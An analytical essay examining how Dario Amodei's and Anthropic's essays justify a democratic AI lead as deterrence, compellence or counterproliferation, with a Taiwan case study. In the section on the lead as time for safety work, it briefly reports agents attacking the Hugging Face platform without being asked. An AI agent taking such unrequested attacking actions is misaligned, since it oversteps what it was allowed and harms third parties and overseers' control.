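# Deterrence, compellence and counterproliferation in the case for AI superiority

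## The three aims and the essays that state them

A state with an advantage over a rival can attempt deterrence (discouraging the rival from attacking), compellence (pressing it into a concession) or counterproliferation (keeping it from acquiring a weapon or a technology). Strategists developed these ideas mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. The ideas now bear on artificial intelligence because some leading developers, above all the American company Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei, argue that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI, and expect the benefits to include all three.

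Suppose that a democracy has an 18-month AI lead over its main rival, an autocracy. Its best systems can do today what the rival's best systems will be able to do in 18 months. Anthropic wrote in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and 18 months is the midpoint of that range.

The head of that government could tell officials to use the lead to prevent an invasion of a friendly island. If they succeed, the rival's fleet stays in port, but officials may never learn whether the lead kept it there, since the rival's leaders may have had no plan to invade.

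Or the instruction could be to obtain a concession, for example that the rival open its largest data centres to foreign inspectors. Success is then easy to identify, because it happens on a particular date, when the inspectors are let in. Everyone can also see that the rival's leaders gave way, which is one reason to expect them to resist.

The government could also decide to prevent the rival from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. This policy succeeds as long as the rival fails, even if its leaders agree to nothing and keep trying for years. A lead alone would not be enough, because a rival that is 18 months behind will have an equivalent system 18 months later if nobody interferes. The government would have to keep lengthening the lead or stop the rival's project.

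### Coercion and brute force

The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished two ways of using force. With brute force, a state gets its result by direct action, whatever the opponent chooses, as when an army occupies a hill or a bomber destroys a factory. With coercion, a state threatens harm so that the opponent will choose to give way to avoid it. Brute force therefore requires mainly strength, while coercion also requires an opponent who understands the demand, believes the threat and would rather comply than suffer the consequences.

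Deterrence is coercion meant to keep an opponent from acting. A state convinces the opponent that acting would leave it worse off than holding back, either because the action would probably fail (deterrence by denial) or because the state would punish the opponent whether or not the action succeeded (deterrence by punishment). The state can wait once it has made its position clear and has the forces to back it.

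Schelling coined the word "compellence" for the use of threats or pressure to make an opponent do something, or stop something it is already doing. Compellence usually needs a deadline, because an opponent can put off an undated demand forever. Whether a threat counts as deterrent or compellent depends on the baseline, the state of affairs from which change is measured.

Counterproliferation here means all measures meant to stop a rival state from acquiring a capability, including withholding supplies, sabotage and air strikes. American officials often use the word only for military measures and call treaties and export controls "nonproliferation". The broader sense suits AI because people have proposed measures across the whole range.

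Counterproliferation is a goal that a state can pursue by either of the methods Schelling distinguishes, brute force and coercion. Bombing a data centre is brute force. Supply denial, the withholding of inputs such as chips and chipmaking equipment, is also brute force in Schelling's sense, because it works whether or not the rival's leaders change their minds. (It differs from deterrence by denial, which concerns an attack's prospects rather than the supply of goods.) Threatening to bomb the data centre unless work stops is coercion. One coercive proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

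Coercion depends on credibility, the degree to which the opponent believes that the other side will carry out a threat or promise. In the 18-month example, the lead would deter the rival only if the rival believed that the lead existed, that it gave the democracy a usable military or economic advantage, and that the government would accept the risks of using it.

Coercion also requires assurance, the promise that the opponent will come to no harm if it complies. If the rival's leaders expect the democracy to undermine their government whether or not they admit the inspectors, a bigger threat does not help, because admitting the inspectors gains them nothing.

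Escalation is the growth of a conflict in violence or scope, often through steps that each side sees as mere replies to the other. An AI lead could cause escalation by provoking what historians call preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. This is a conjecture about how leaders would reason, but any government that sees its position getting worse could have the same motive, even if it is not unusually aggressive.

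### What counts as an AI lead

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he describes it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on a task by itself for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is close to AGI, though some of the criteria are stricter. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every strategically important field. There is no agreed test for whether a system has reached any of these levels. This matters most for counterproliferation, because a government would have to know how close its rival was to reaching one.

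Progress towards the thresholds depends heavily on compute, the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, used to train and run AI models. American firms design most of the best chips, and companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands provide much of the manufacturing and machinery. The United States uses export controls, legal limits on what companies may sell abroad, to keep the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Developers legitimately distill their own models, as NDTV notes in *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The dispute is over companies that distill another developer's model without permission.

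Unless another measure is stated, an AI lead is the time by which one side's best systems precede the other's equivalent ones. The size of the lead depends heavily on the measure. 80,000 Hours, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, reports that across dozens of tests China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, while the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The 18-month lead in the example would be nearly three times the present gap in models.

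Bauschard, who writes on education and competitive debate, doubts that "leading in AI" means much unless someone specifies which capability is ahead and what it lets one side do to the other. For example, the United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has more AI at work in its factories and vehicles. Anthropic partly agrees. It treats model intelligence as the most important of four fronts, alongside adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability, but accepts that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by putting them to use faster. Measuring a lead in months is therefore convenient for comparing proposals, but a government that wants to deter an invasion still has to turn that lead into drones, cyber defences or other military capabilities.

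### The five texts

Amodei wrote four of the main texts as personal essays, and Anthropic published the fifth under its own name. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly a hopeful sketch of what a good world with powerful AI could look like in health, neuroscience, economic development, governance and work. The case for a democratic lead takes up a few paragraphs of the part on peace and governance, where Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain and slow adversaries' access to it.

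*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is the companion piece on dangers. Amodei sorts them into five groups and offers defences against each. He discusses the AI lead under the seizure of power by states and other large actors. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about there, but he also lists democracies that turn AI on their own citizens and, with some awkwardness, AI companies.

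In May 2026 Anthropic followed with *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, the most directly political of the five papers. In one scenario American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028; in the other, Chinese laboratories are a few months behind and China is deploying its systems faster. Anthropic wrote the paper to persuade American policymakers to tighten export controls, act against unauthorised distillation and promote American AI abroad. Deterrence, compellence and counterproliferation all appear as aims within a few pages, though in ordinary language and without Schelling's terms.

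Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) makes recommendations in five policy areas, the last of which is geopolitics. The lead now belongs to a coalition whose members share chips, defend one another and follow common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei shifts the emphasis and argues that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposes three steps: embed outside evaluators in each company, coordinate among companies in democracies, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The lead matters to this plan because, as Bauschard summarises it, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

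Reading the four essays together is fair to Amodei. According to Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea* (2026), when critics accused him in November 2026 of wanting to hand government over to machines, he cited all four as evidence that he had always wanted AI under democratic control. Still, these are the views of one man and one company, and other developers may mean something different by "winning".

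### Why a company's essays matter, and what it stands to gain

Anthropic's writing matters to policy even though governments have their own strategists and a company cannot deter anyone. This is partly because the company makes the systems a government would rely on. Amodei says it supplies the American and allied defence and intelligence communities so that democracies can resist autocracies. The company also lobbies. It released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models with the June essay and promised substantial funding to support it, and in the essay Amodei endorses pending export-control bills by name.

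After the September essay, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). NDTV points out that he and Amodei nonetheless agree on keeping China from catching up, and that Amodei's call for a lead "as large as possible" echoes language from the Biden administration. Influence between Amodei and officials therefore runs both ways. Chinese commentators read the essay as a statement of American strategy. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. This matters for assurance because the promises of peaceful intent in such essays reach Beijing alongside the demand for superiority.

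Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. NDTV reports that cheap Chinese models threaten to take customers from Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI. The measures Anthropic recommends would hinder the companies that build those models. In September 2026 it accused one of them, Moonshot AI, of routing nearly 300,000 user requests through its model Claude and passing off the answers as Moonshot's. The Decoder mentions a $200 million Pentagon contract and critics who say that Anthropic stokes fear to limit competition. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company also filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June 2026, close to when the policy essay was published.

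Amodei's best reply is that he asks for measures that would burden his own company. He wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, including Anthropic's, and he has committed the company to embedded evaluators without waiting for competitors. A sceptic can answer that a large firm bears the cost of testing more easily than a small one. Neither point settles whether the strategic argument is right. Anthropic's commercial interest is still a reason to look for outside confirmation of the facts it supplies, and one of them has some outside support. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that shares many of the company's worries about AI risk but does not sell models, also concludes that Chinese developers could not keep up without American help.

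Applied to the 18-month example, the aims come apart as follows.

| Aim | Who must do what | By when | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The rival must refrain from invading | No deadline: for as long as it is able to invade | The rival, if it attacks; until then the leading state keeps its threat or defences in place |
| Compellence | The rival must open its data centres to inspectors | By a date that the leading state sets, before its lead shrinks | The leading state, which makes the demand and applies pressure until the rival complies |
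| Counterproliferation | By brute force: the leading state and its suppliers must withhold the inputs or wreck the project. By coercion: the rival must hold back or stop | Before the rival reaches AGI, and then for as long as the policy lasts | The leading state, by cutting off supplies, attacking or issuing a threat |

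## What the essays say an AI lead is for

Readers of the essays by Amodei and Anthropic have to work out which aim each passage serves. It helps to ask whose behaviour must change, what the leading state threatens or offers, and what happens if the other side refuses. Amodei and Anthropic usually say whose behaviour must change, but they seldom say what happens after a refusal.

### The "entente" and its final bargain

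In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes an "entente" of democracies that would first seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to a widening group of countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. As it grew, it would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off accepting the same bargain. They would "give up competing with democracies", receive the benefits, and "not fight a superior foe". The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the central passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his attack on the idea.

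Deterrence, compellence and counterproliferation all appear in these few lines. Blocking the supply of chips is counterproliferation. The carrot goes first to third countries, whose support the coalition wants. The stick is harder to classify because the lines don't specify what happens after a refusal.

A rival might turn the bargain down and keep building AI, but attack nobody. If the coalition would leave it alone, the stick only deters attacks, and the rival loses only the benefits it declined. If the coalition would fight it for continuing to compete, the stick is a tool of compellence, and since the competition is in AI, the demand is also coercive counterproliferation. Amodei may well have meant the milder version, which relies mainly on isolation and missed benefits. The difference matters greatly to the rival's leaders, though, because only the harsher version threatens them with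 war for continuing to build AI.

It is also unclear what the bargain would require of an autocracy. Other countries agree to support a strategy to promote democracy, so an autocracy that took "the same bargain" would be supporting a strategy directed against its own form of government. *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay* (North, 2025) reproduces further passages that make this worse from an autocrat's point of view. Amodei wants democracies to "win the information war" and perhaps to supply information and AI services that autocracies cannot block or monitor. He thinks there is a good chance that free information undermines authoritarian rule. He also thinks democracies should "set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives, partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. These aims may be good, but they make it difficult to promise the rival's leaders that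 they will be safe if they comply.

North, a British writer who is sceptical of the whole essay, doubts both the carrot and the stick. Amodei compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, and North replies that the nuclear stand-off continued despite it. That objection is a little unfair, since the programme mostly concerned countries without nuclear weapons and could hardly have disarmed the Soviet Union. But it does count against the final step of the entente, where the carrot has to work on the main rival. North also thinks that autocracies expect the West to lack the will for a crusade against authoritarianism. If he is right, they will doubt the stick however good the coalition's AI becomes.

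### Deterrence with no named attack

Anthropic's May 2026 paper contains the plainest statement about deterrence. In the scenario where America keeps a commanding lead, the American advantage is "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Anthropic does not name an act of aggression or a response to one. "Aggression" could mean an invasion, a blockade, an attack on power stations or the theft of a model, and deterring each would require different forces and a different threat. Anthropic mentions Taiwan only as one of the places whose companies helped build the chip industry.

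The sentences just before this one come closest to describing a mechanism. In them, government and private security teams use advanced AI to remove weaknesses from their systems, which makes it harder for Chinese hackers to get in and stay in. This is deterrence by denial in one domain. Even there, an attempted intrusion takes far fewer resources than an attempted invasion, so better defences may reduce successful attacks without discouraging many attempts.

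Amodei's June 2026 essay gives more detail about means. He says members of his coalition should "work together to defend each other with AI and from adversaries' AI", and lists what they should produce or share: cyberdefences, drones, manufacturing, computing power for classified work, weapons research and intelligence. A rival that saw these in place might well decide that an attack would fail. However, he lists only capabilities and proposes no commitment like the North Atlantic Treaty's, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. He also does not discuss what the coalition would do for a threatened democracy outside it.

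He claims that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could resemble Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He pictures 100 million AI "geniuses", with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. If this were right, an attack would be hopeless and the threat could stay vague. But the comparison depends on intellectual work turning quickly into equipment. Bauschard objects that somebody must also source minerals, build factories, train engineers and move the drones to where the fighting is. Three years is also twice the lead in our example.

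In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains why the United States might need an AI lead even though it has nuclear weapons. Powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate. In a footnote, he adds that an attacker might use a drone swarm, which is more severe than a conventional attack but less severe than a nuclear one, betting that the defender would not respond with nuclear weapons. He admits that none of this may be feasible but says the stakes are too high to rely on that.

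Amodei next argues that drones, cyberdefences and protection against propaganda will work only if the defender has "comparably powerful AI". Taken alone, that is an argument for parity. To argue for superiority, he also needs the premise that each generation of AI helps to build the next, so that whoever is ahead may pull further ahead and become impossible to catch. If leads grow in this way, a balance is unstable and it is better for a democracy to be ahead. If they do not, rough equality might deter conquest just as well while alarming Beijing less. Chinese leaders can, after all, apply the submarine argument to their own nuclear forces, and Amodei notes that disagreements about whether nuclear deterrence still works could be destabilising.

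His second reason for not being content with a balance is that several powers with equal AI could each repress their own people indefinitely, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This concerns how autocracies treat their own citizens, not how to deter attacks, and a state that wants to change that treatment has to compel, persuade or interfere.

### Concessions with no stated demand

The key passage on compellence is also in the May 2026 paper, which says a commanding lead gives the United States "significant leverage with which to incentivize cooperation from Beijing" on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Elsewhere Anthropic calls the lead a prerequisite for democracies to obtain "favorable terms with authoritarian states". It is clear that China is expected to change its behaviour, but much less clear what it would have to do, by when, or what consequences it would face if it declined.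 "Strategic competition" could include anything from the size of the Chinese navy to the use of AI in nuclear command. China would resist a request to stop building warships much more strongly than a request to publish safety tests.

"Incentivize" can mean offering rewards or making threats. The obvious reward is access to American chips, which Chinese developers badly want. But the lead Anthropic argues for depends on withholding those chips, and the paper's first recommendation is to withhold them more strictly. The United States could instead offer access to finished models, or lower tariffs, though tariffs have little to do with AI. Anthropic doesn't specify any threats. A lead produces concessions only if it gives negotiators something to offer or threaten.

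Anthropic also asserts that the prospects for productive talks on AI safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", but cites no past negotiation as evidence. This is plausible if a weaker party bargains harder for access, but less plausible if the weaker party suspects that safety rules would keep it in second place.

The June essay contains a more complete offer. Amodei wants to make joining the democratic coalition steadily more attractive and staying out steadily less so. A country that joins must reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. In return it gets chips, economic benefits and help with defence, which it goes without if it refuses. Amodei adds that every member keeps full authority over its own affairs, which is about as close as the five texts come to an explicit assurance. A wavering government could understand such an offer,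 perhaps one that has large data centres but no frontier developers of its own, a group Amodei discusses in his January essay.

The offer suits China much less well, because the Communist Party would have to give up AI surveillance. Amodei noted in January that the party already uses it, including against the Uyghurs. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes the related criticism that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but largely leaves out the institutional lesson of the nuclear age. His coalition would share technology among friends, restrict it for adversaries, and leave universal participation as a distant hope. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 supports the criticism, because the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it at the height of their rivalry.

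Amodei himself doubts that any bargain would get a rival to give up AI. In the January essay he argues that if democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He does not see "how we could possibly convince them to stop", given the value of the technology and the lack of any means of enforcement. This is in tension with the 2024 hope that rivals will give up competing. He could reply that he was describing two different moments, one before the coalition has isolated its adversaries and one after, but then his argument depends on what happens in between. In September 2026 he makes global coordination the third step of his plan for slowing down, with the qualification "to the extent this is possible".

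### Delay, and disruption from the inside

The texts are far more concrete about supply denial than about any other measure. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models that impressed the industry, Amodei wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important", as quoted in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. A year later he argued against selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party and called refusing such sales "perhaps the most important single action we can take". Anthropic's May paper lists specific loopholes: smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, the sale and servicing of older chipmaking machines, and the fake accounts developers use to distill American models.

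This policy mostly requires people on the democratic side to change their behaviour. American officials have to enforce the controls, allied governments have to match them, and companies have to give up sales. The policy does not require Beijing's agreement, but it would have a serious gap if the Netherlands or Japan refused to cooperate.

The texts describe delaying China's development of AGI. In January, Amodei wrote of slowing the autocracies "for a few years", and in Anthropic's good scenario, China gets the equivalent of America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. Neither text contains a plan for stopping Chinese development altogether, but the hope of turning a temporary lead into a lasting one recurs. North quotes a line from 2024 in which Amodei thinks democracies may be able to "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", and the argument about self-improving AI also suggests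 that a lead could last. If that hope fails, the value of delay depends entirely on what the leading side does before its rival catches up. Anthropic says democracies would have "breathing room" to set rules and norms.

One phrase in the January essay goes well beyond export controls. Amodei wants to empower democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He attaches no demand to this, so the target could do nothing to make it stop, which makes it brute force in Schelling's scheme. It would be counterproliferation if the services sabotaged AI laboratories, but Amodei does not say what they would disrupt, and he might equally mean helping dissidents or hacking the security police. The MAIM proposal at least makes sabotage conditional on a bid for AI dominance, which a government can choose not to make.

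The same paragraph ends with a different ambition, that a coalition with predominance in AI could "contain" autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses". In June, Amodei writes that democracies should be in a position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remain committed to repression. Containment, the name of American policy towards the Soviet Union after 1947, usually means stopping an opponent from expanding while leaving its government in place. A regime that expects containment can therefore be fairly safe if it does not expand, but that restraint would not protect it from disruption from the inside.

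Amodei also raises what he calls an "even stronger version" of his position, that once powerful AI exists, autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept". He presents this as a view one could hold rather than as a policy, and it may be closer to a historical prediction, since he compares autocracy to feudalism after the industrial revolution. An official in Beijing looking for signs that the democracies would settle for containment would still find it discouraging.

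### Self-defence and setting the rules

Some of the best arguments for a lead have little to do with influencing an opponent. In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies strong enough to avoid being "undermined, conquered, or sabotaged", as North quotes him. In January 2026 he gave high priority to defending democracies already under attack, such as Ukraine and, in the case of cyberattacks, Taiwan. Russia has invaded Ukraine, so help there comes after deterrence has failed.

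Anthropic has one good example of how a head start can help. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds weaknesses in software and combines them into attacks. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more of the browser's security bugs in a single month with the model's help than in all of 2025. It argues that if a Chinese developer had reached that level first, the Chinese government could have used the model to break further into American infrastructure. The Firefox figure comes from the company that sells the model, but the reasoning is sound. A repaired browser protects its users even if no foreign leader knows about the repair. A short lead is also enough, provided that people install the updates before attackers have a similar tool.

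The same equipment can provide both defence and deterrence by denial, but deterrence works only if the attacker learns about the defences and decides not to attack. Much of the case for AI superiority is a case for good defences, and that part holds even if one doubts that a lead would deter Beijing.

Setting rules for AI is another purpose that fits none of the three aims. Anthropic believes that the political systems where the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for its use. This happens mostly through trade, since American standards come with the American chips and models that other countries buy. That could give the United States a good deal of influence over its customers, but much less over a rival with its own models and market. North points out that authoritarian governments are already quite good at controlling what reaches their citizens' phones.

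### The lead as time for safety work

The purpose of a lead that Amodei works out most carefully is to gain time, which does not require the rival to change its behaviour. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies "a buffer" that they can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. That work is largely alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend for them.

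By September 2026 Amodei thought the need for more time had become more urgent. He points to AI's growing role in building its own successors and to an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In his view, slowing down would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of that time, whereas today's models are an almost endless source of insight.

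Democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead. Amodei fears that if they slowed by more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead and, in words that Bauschard quotes, "militarily dominate democracies".

If American companies started with the 18-month lead and worked at half speed for two years while Chinese companies kept their usual pace, the Americans would make 12 months' worth of ordinary progress and the Chinese 24, so the lead would shrink to six months. At today's gap, which 80,000 Hours put at about six and a half months for models, the same slowdown would leave China about five and a half months ahead. The present lead is therefore too small for the year or two of slower progress that Amodei wants. He needs a bigger lead or a Chinese slowdown, which explains why he also wants tighter chip controls.

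This calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Anthropic is right that Chinese developers stay close by distilling American models, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, and each month of delay would shorten the lead by less than a month. But theft of a finished model could eliminate the lead at once. Officials would also need to know the size of the lead fairly accurately, or they might delay for longer than it allowed.

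The harder problem is that companies might not use the buffer for safety. An American company that is 18 months ahead of China may be only one month ahead of another American company, and competition between the two could use up the whole period without any extra testing. Amodei recognizes this problem and proposes a remedy in both essays. In January he proposed a common legal framework for companies in democracies. In September he proposed that the companies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Without an arrangement of this kind, a lead over China makes caution possible but does not bring it about.

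Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that pursuing the lead destroys the time it is supposed to create. If the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners. He calls this a "suicide race" because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and both sides lose if either builds it before it can be controlled. He would rather each country, out of self-interest, use ordinary safety standards to hold back AGI and meanwhile profit from "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of racing, warning that a neck-and-neck contest would put developers under more pressure to skip safety tests and could make governments reluctant to regulate.

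Both effects are believable. Trying to gain a lead adds to the pressure on everybody, but a lead, once secure, relieves pressure on the country that has it. Amodei's September essay moves somewhat closer to Tegmark on speed, but the two still disagree strongly about China. This is partly because Tegmark thinks scaling quickly will probably lead to loss of control, whereas Amodei fears a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow at least as much as he fears loss of control.

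Bauschard argues that the September essay contradicts itself, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control yet treats China's AI as an obedient weapon. Amodei partly answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he expects the Chinese projects to run the alignment risks too and warns of military domination "even if they avoid those risks". The criticism is stronger against the American side, because a lead in systems that one cannot control is useless for all of these purposes.

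### How others describe the prize

Amodei's vagueness is less unusual when compared with what his peers have said. In January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration in the *Wall Street Journal* to secure "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". (Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.) That same month Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts this and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who, in an essay against safety regulation, called Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. Wang and Andreessen both seem to treat winning as the purpose, and they say little about what a winner does next.

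Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more specific in a *Washington Post* article of July 2024. He presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread the benefits widely, and AI led by authoritarian governments, which would use it to spy on their citizens and build cyberweapons. He called for better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and investment, and new international norms. In the terms used here, this is mainly self-defence and rule-setting with a little supply denial, and it includes no specific demand of Beijing.

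Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest account of how the aims might connect in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argued that a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He wanted the United States to use part of its lead to work on safety, and to offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology, and China would accept common safety norms and limits on the technology's spread.

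Chinese leaders might not wait until their defeat was obvious, and Aschenbrenner worried about a last-minute attack on the American project. But his proposal includes a demand, a reward, an assurance and a rough date. Amodei's entente is similar but lacks several of these elements.

### A charitable reading

It would be unreasonable to expect war plans from these texts. Anthropic released its May paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip licences and access to cloud computing, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guesses in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei wrote the January essay for people who know the basics but have not thought much about the subject. Such readers do not need a list of red lines. A company also has no authority to threaten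 anyone, and a government might be annoyed if its supplier announced what the government would fight for.

This excuses the omissions but limits what one can take from the texts. When Anthropic calls a lead a powerful deterrent, it is telling policymakers about a benefit it expects without showing how that benefit would come about.

The aims may also be a sequence, in which democracies first deny chips to their rivals and so lengthen their lead. The lead protects them through the most dangerous years and gives them time for safety work, while the benefits of membership draw more countries into the coalition. The democracies offer terms to the remaining rivals only after that, from a position of strength. Good evidence supports this reading. In the 2024 passage the adversaries come round "eventually", in June 2026 the coalition grows step by step, and Anthropic describes a cycle in which the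 lead and the coalition strengthen each other. The reading would explain why Amodei could despair in January of persuading autocracies to stop and still hope in June that they would join. It would also explain why chip controls get so much more detail than anything else, since they come first and Congress can vote on them now.

The sequence lacks a rule for moving from one stage to the next. At some point the coalition must stop withholding chips from a rival and start offering them, and the only trigger in the five texts is that the rival meets the coalition's standards, including an end to AI-powered repression. Chinese leaders can also respond to the whole plan rather than to one stage at a time, because they can read about the final bargain today, while the export controls are already in force.

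## Deterring an attack: the case of Taiwan

Anthropic expects an AI lead to deter aggression but does not specify an attack, and nobody can judge the claim without one. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan is the obvious test. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, and Taiwan's chip factories give it an extra motive. An invading army would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest and bring its supplies across the same water. A lead deters the invasion if it makes Chinese leaders less willing to order it, whether or not the lead would help the United States win the resulting war.

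### Denial, punishment and the protection of others

A state can deter an invasion by threatening to defeat it (denial) or to harm the attacker even if the invasion succeeds, for example through air strikes or the loss of trade (punishment). The American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who drew this distinction in 1959, thought denial more persuasive, because an attacker can observe the defender's forces but has to guess whether the defender would carry out a punishment. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies adds in *Beyond deterrence* (2023) that a defender can demonstrate these forces in exercises.

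Threatening to punish China is an especially doubtful way to protect Taiwan, because China has nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear state can respond to any coercive threat over something important enough to it by raising the risk of nuclear war. AI that let the United States harm China more would not remove that risk. An AI lead would therefore strengthen deterrence most by helping to defeat an invasion.

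The kind of deterrence also depends on how close the opponent is to attacking. The political scientist Patrick Morgan distinguished "general" deterrence, the everyday discouragement of an attack that nobody has yet decided to make, from "immediate" deterrence, which means stopping an opponent that is already preparing to strike. Immediate deterrence is harder because the opponent's leaders have urgent reasons to act, and because calling off an operation after deploying the troops has drawbacks of its own. Chinese planners who have watched American forces improve for years can take that improvement into account before they recommend a war. If the United States instead unveiled a new system while the invasion fleet was loading, deterrence would succeed only if Chinese leaders canceled the operation because of something they had never seen work.

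Taiwan practises direct deterrence when it discourages an attack on itself, while the United States practises extended deterrence when it discourages an attack on Taiwan. Extended deterrence is usually harder because an attacker can often persuade itself that a distant protector will stay out, whereas few people doubt that a country will fight for its own territory. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, points out that the United States had clear military superiority over China in the 1950s, and that a treaty bound it to help defend Taiwan from 1955 to 1980. The treaty has lapsed, and American presidents have usually left open whether they would fight. A better AI model might restore some of that superiority, but it could not restore the commitment to defend Taiwan, which would require a political decision.

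One partial solution is to give Taiwan AI-enabled weapons, since it is easier to believe that Taiwan would use them. But the United States might hesitate to share its best systems for fear that China would steal them.

### A known line and a believable response

Besides credibility and assurance, deterrence requires a red line the attacker knows about and forces the attacker can see. James Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Henry Kissinger described deterrence as the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both. Because the factors multiply, even a very large capability will not deter an opponent who is sure the defender will not fight.

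Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) provide the best systematic evidence on these conditions in *What Deters and Why*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Army. They examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter an attack on another country, and studied four episodes in depth, including Berlin in the early Cold War and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. How strongly the attacker wanted to attack mattered most. The next most important factor was how clear the United States was about its interests and intentions, and they found no failure in which it had been entirely clear. They also concluded that local American forces don't need to be able to win outright, as long as some are present and could prevent a quick defeat.

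These findings suggest that a modest military advantage with a clear commitment may deter better than a large advantage without one. The finding about clarity calls for some caution, however, because governments are likely to speak most clearly about the places they care most about, and attackers may have been responding to that interest instead. Historians also find it easier to notice an ambiguous message after a war than after a crisis that ended peacefully.

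The line is reasonably clear for a full invasion, but much less clear for the crisis that Freymann (2026), in *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, thinks the United States should prepare for. Dozens of Chinese coast guard vessels would start "routine customs inspections" of merchant ships near Taiwan's main ports. No troops would land, and China could halt the inspections whenever it liked. For *Lights Out?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, played a blockade wargame 26 times. In its scenario, too, China first sends its coast guard and a maritime militia, to board and seize ships bound for Taiwan.

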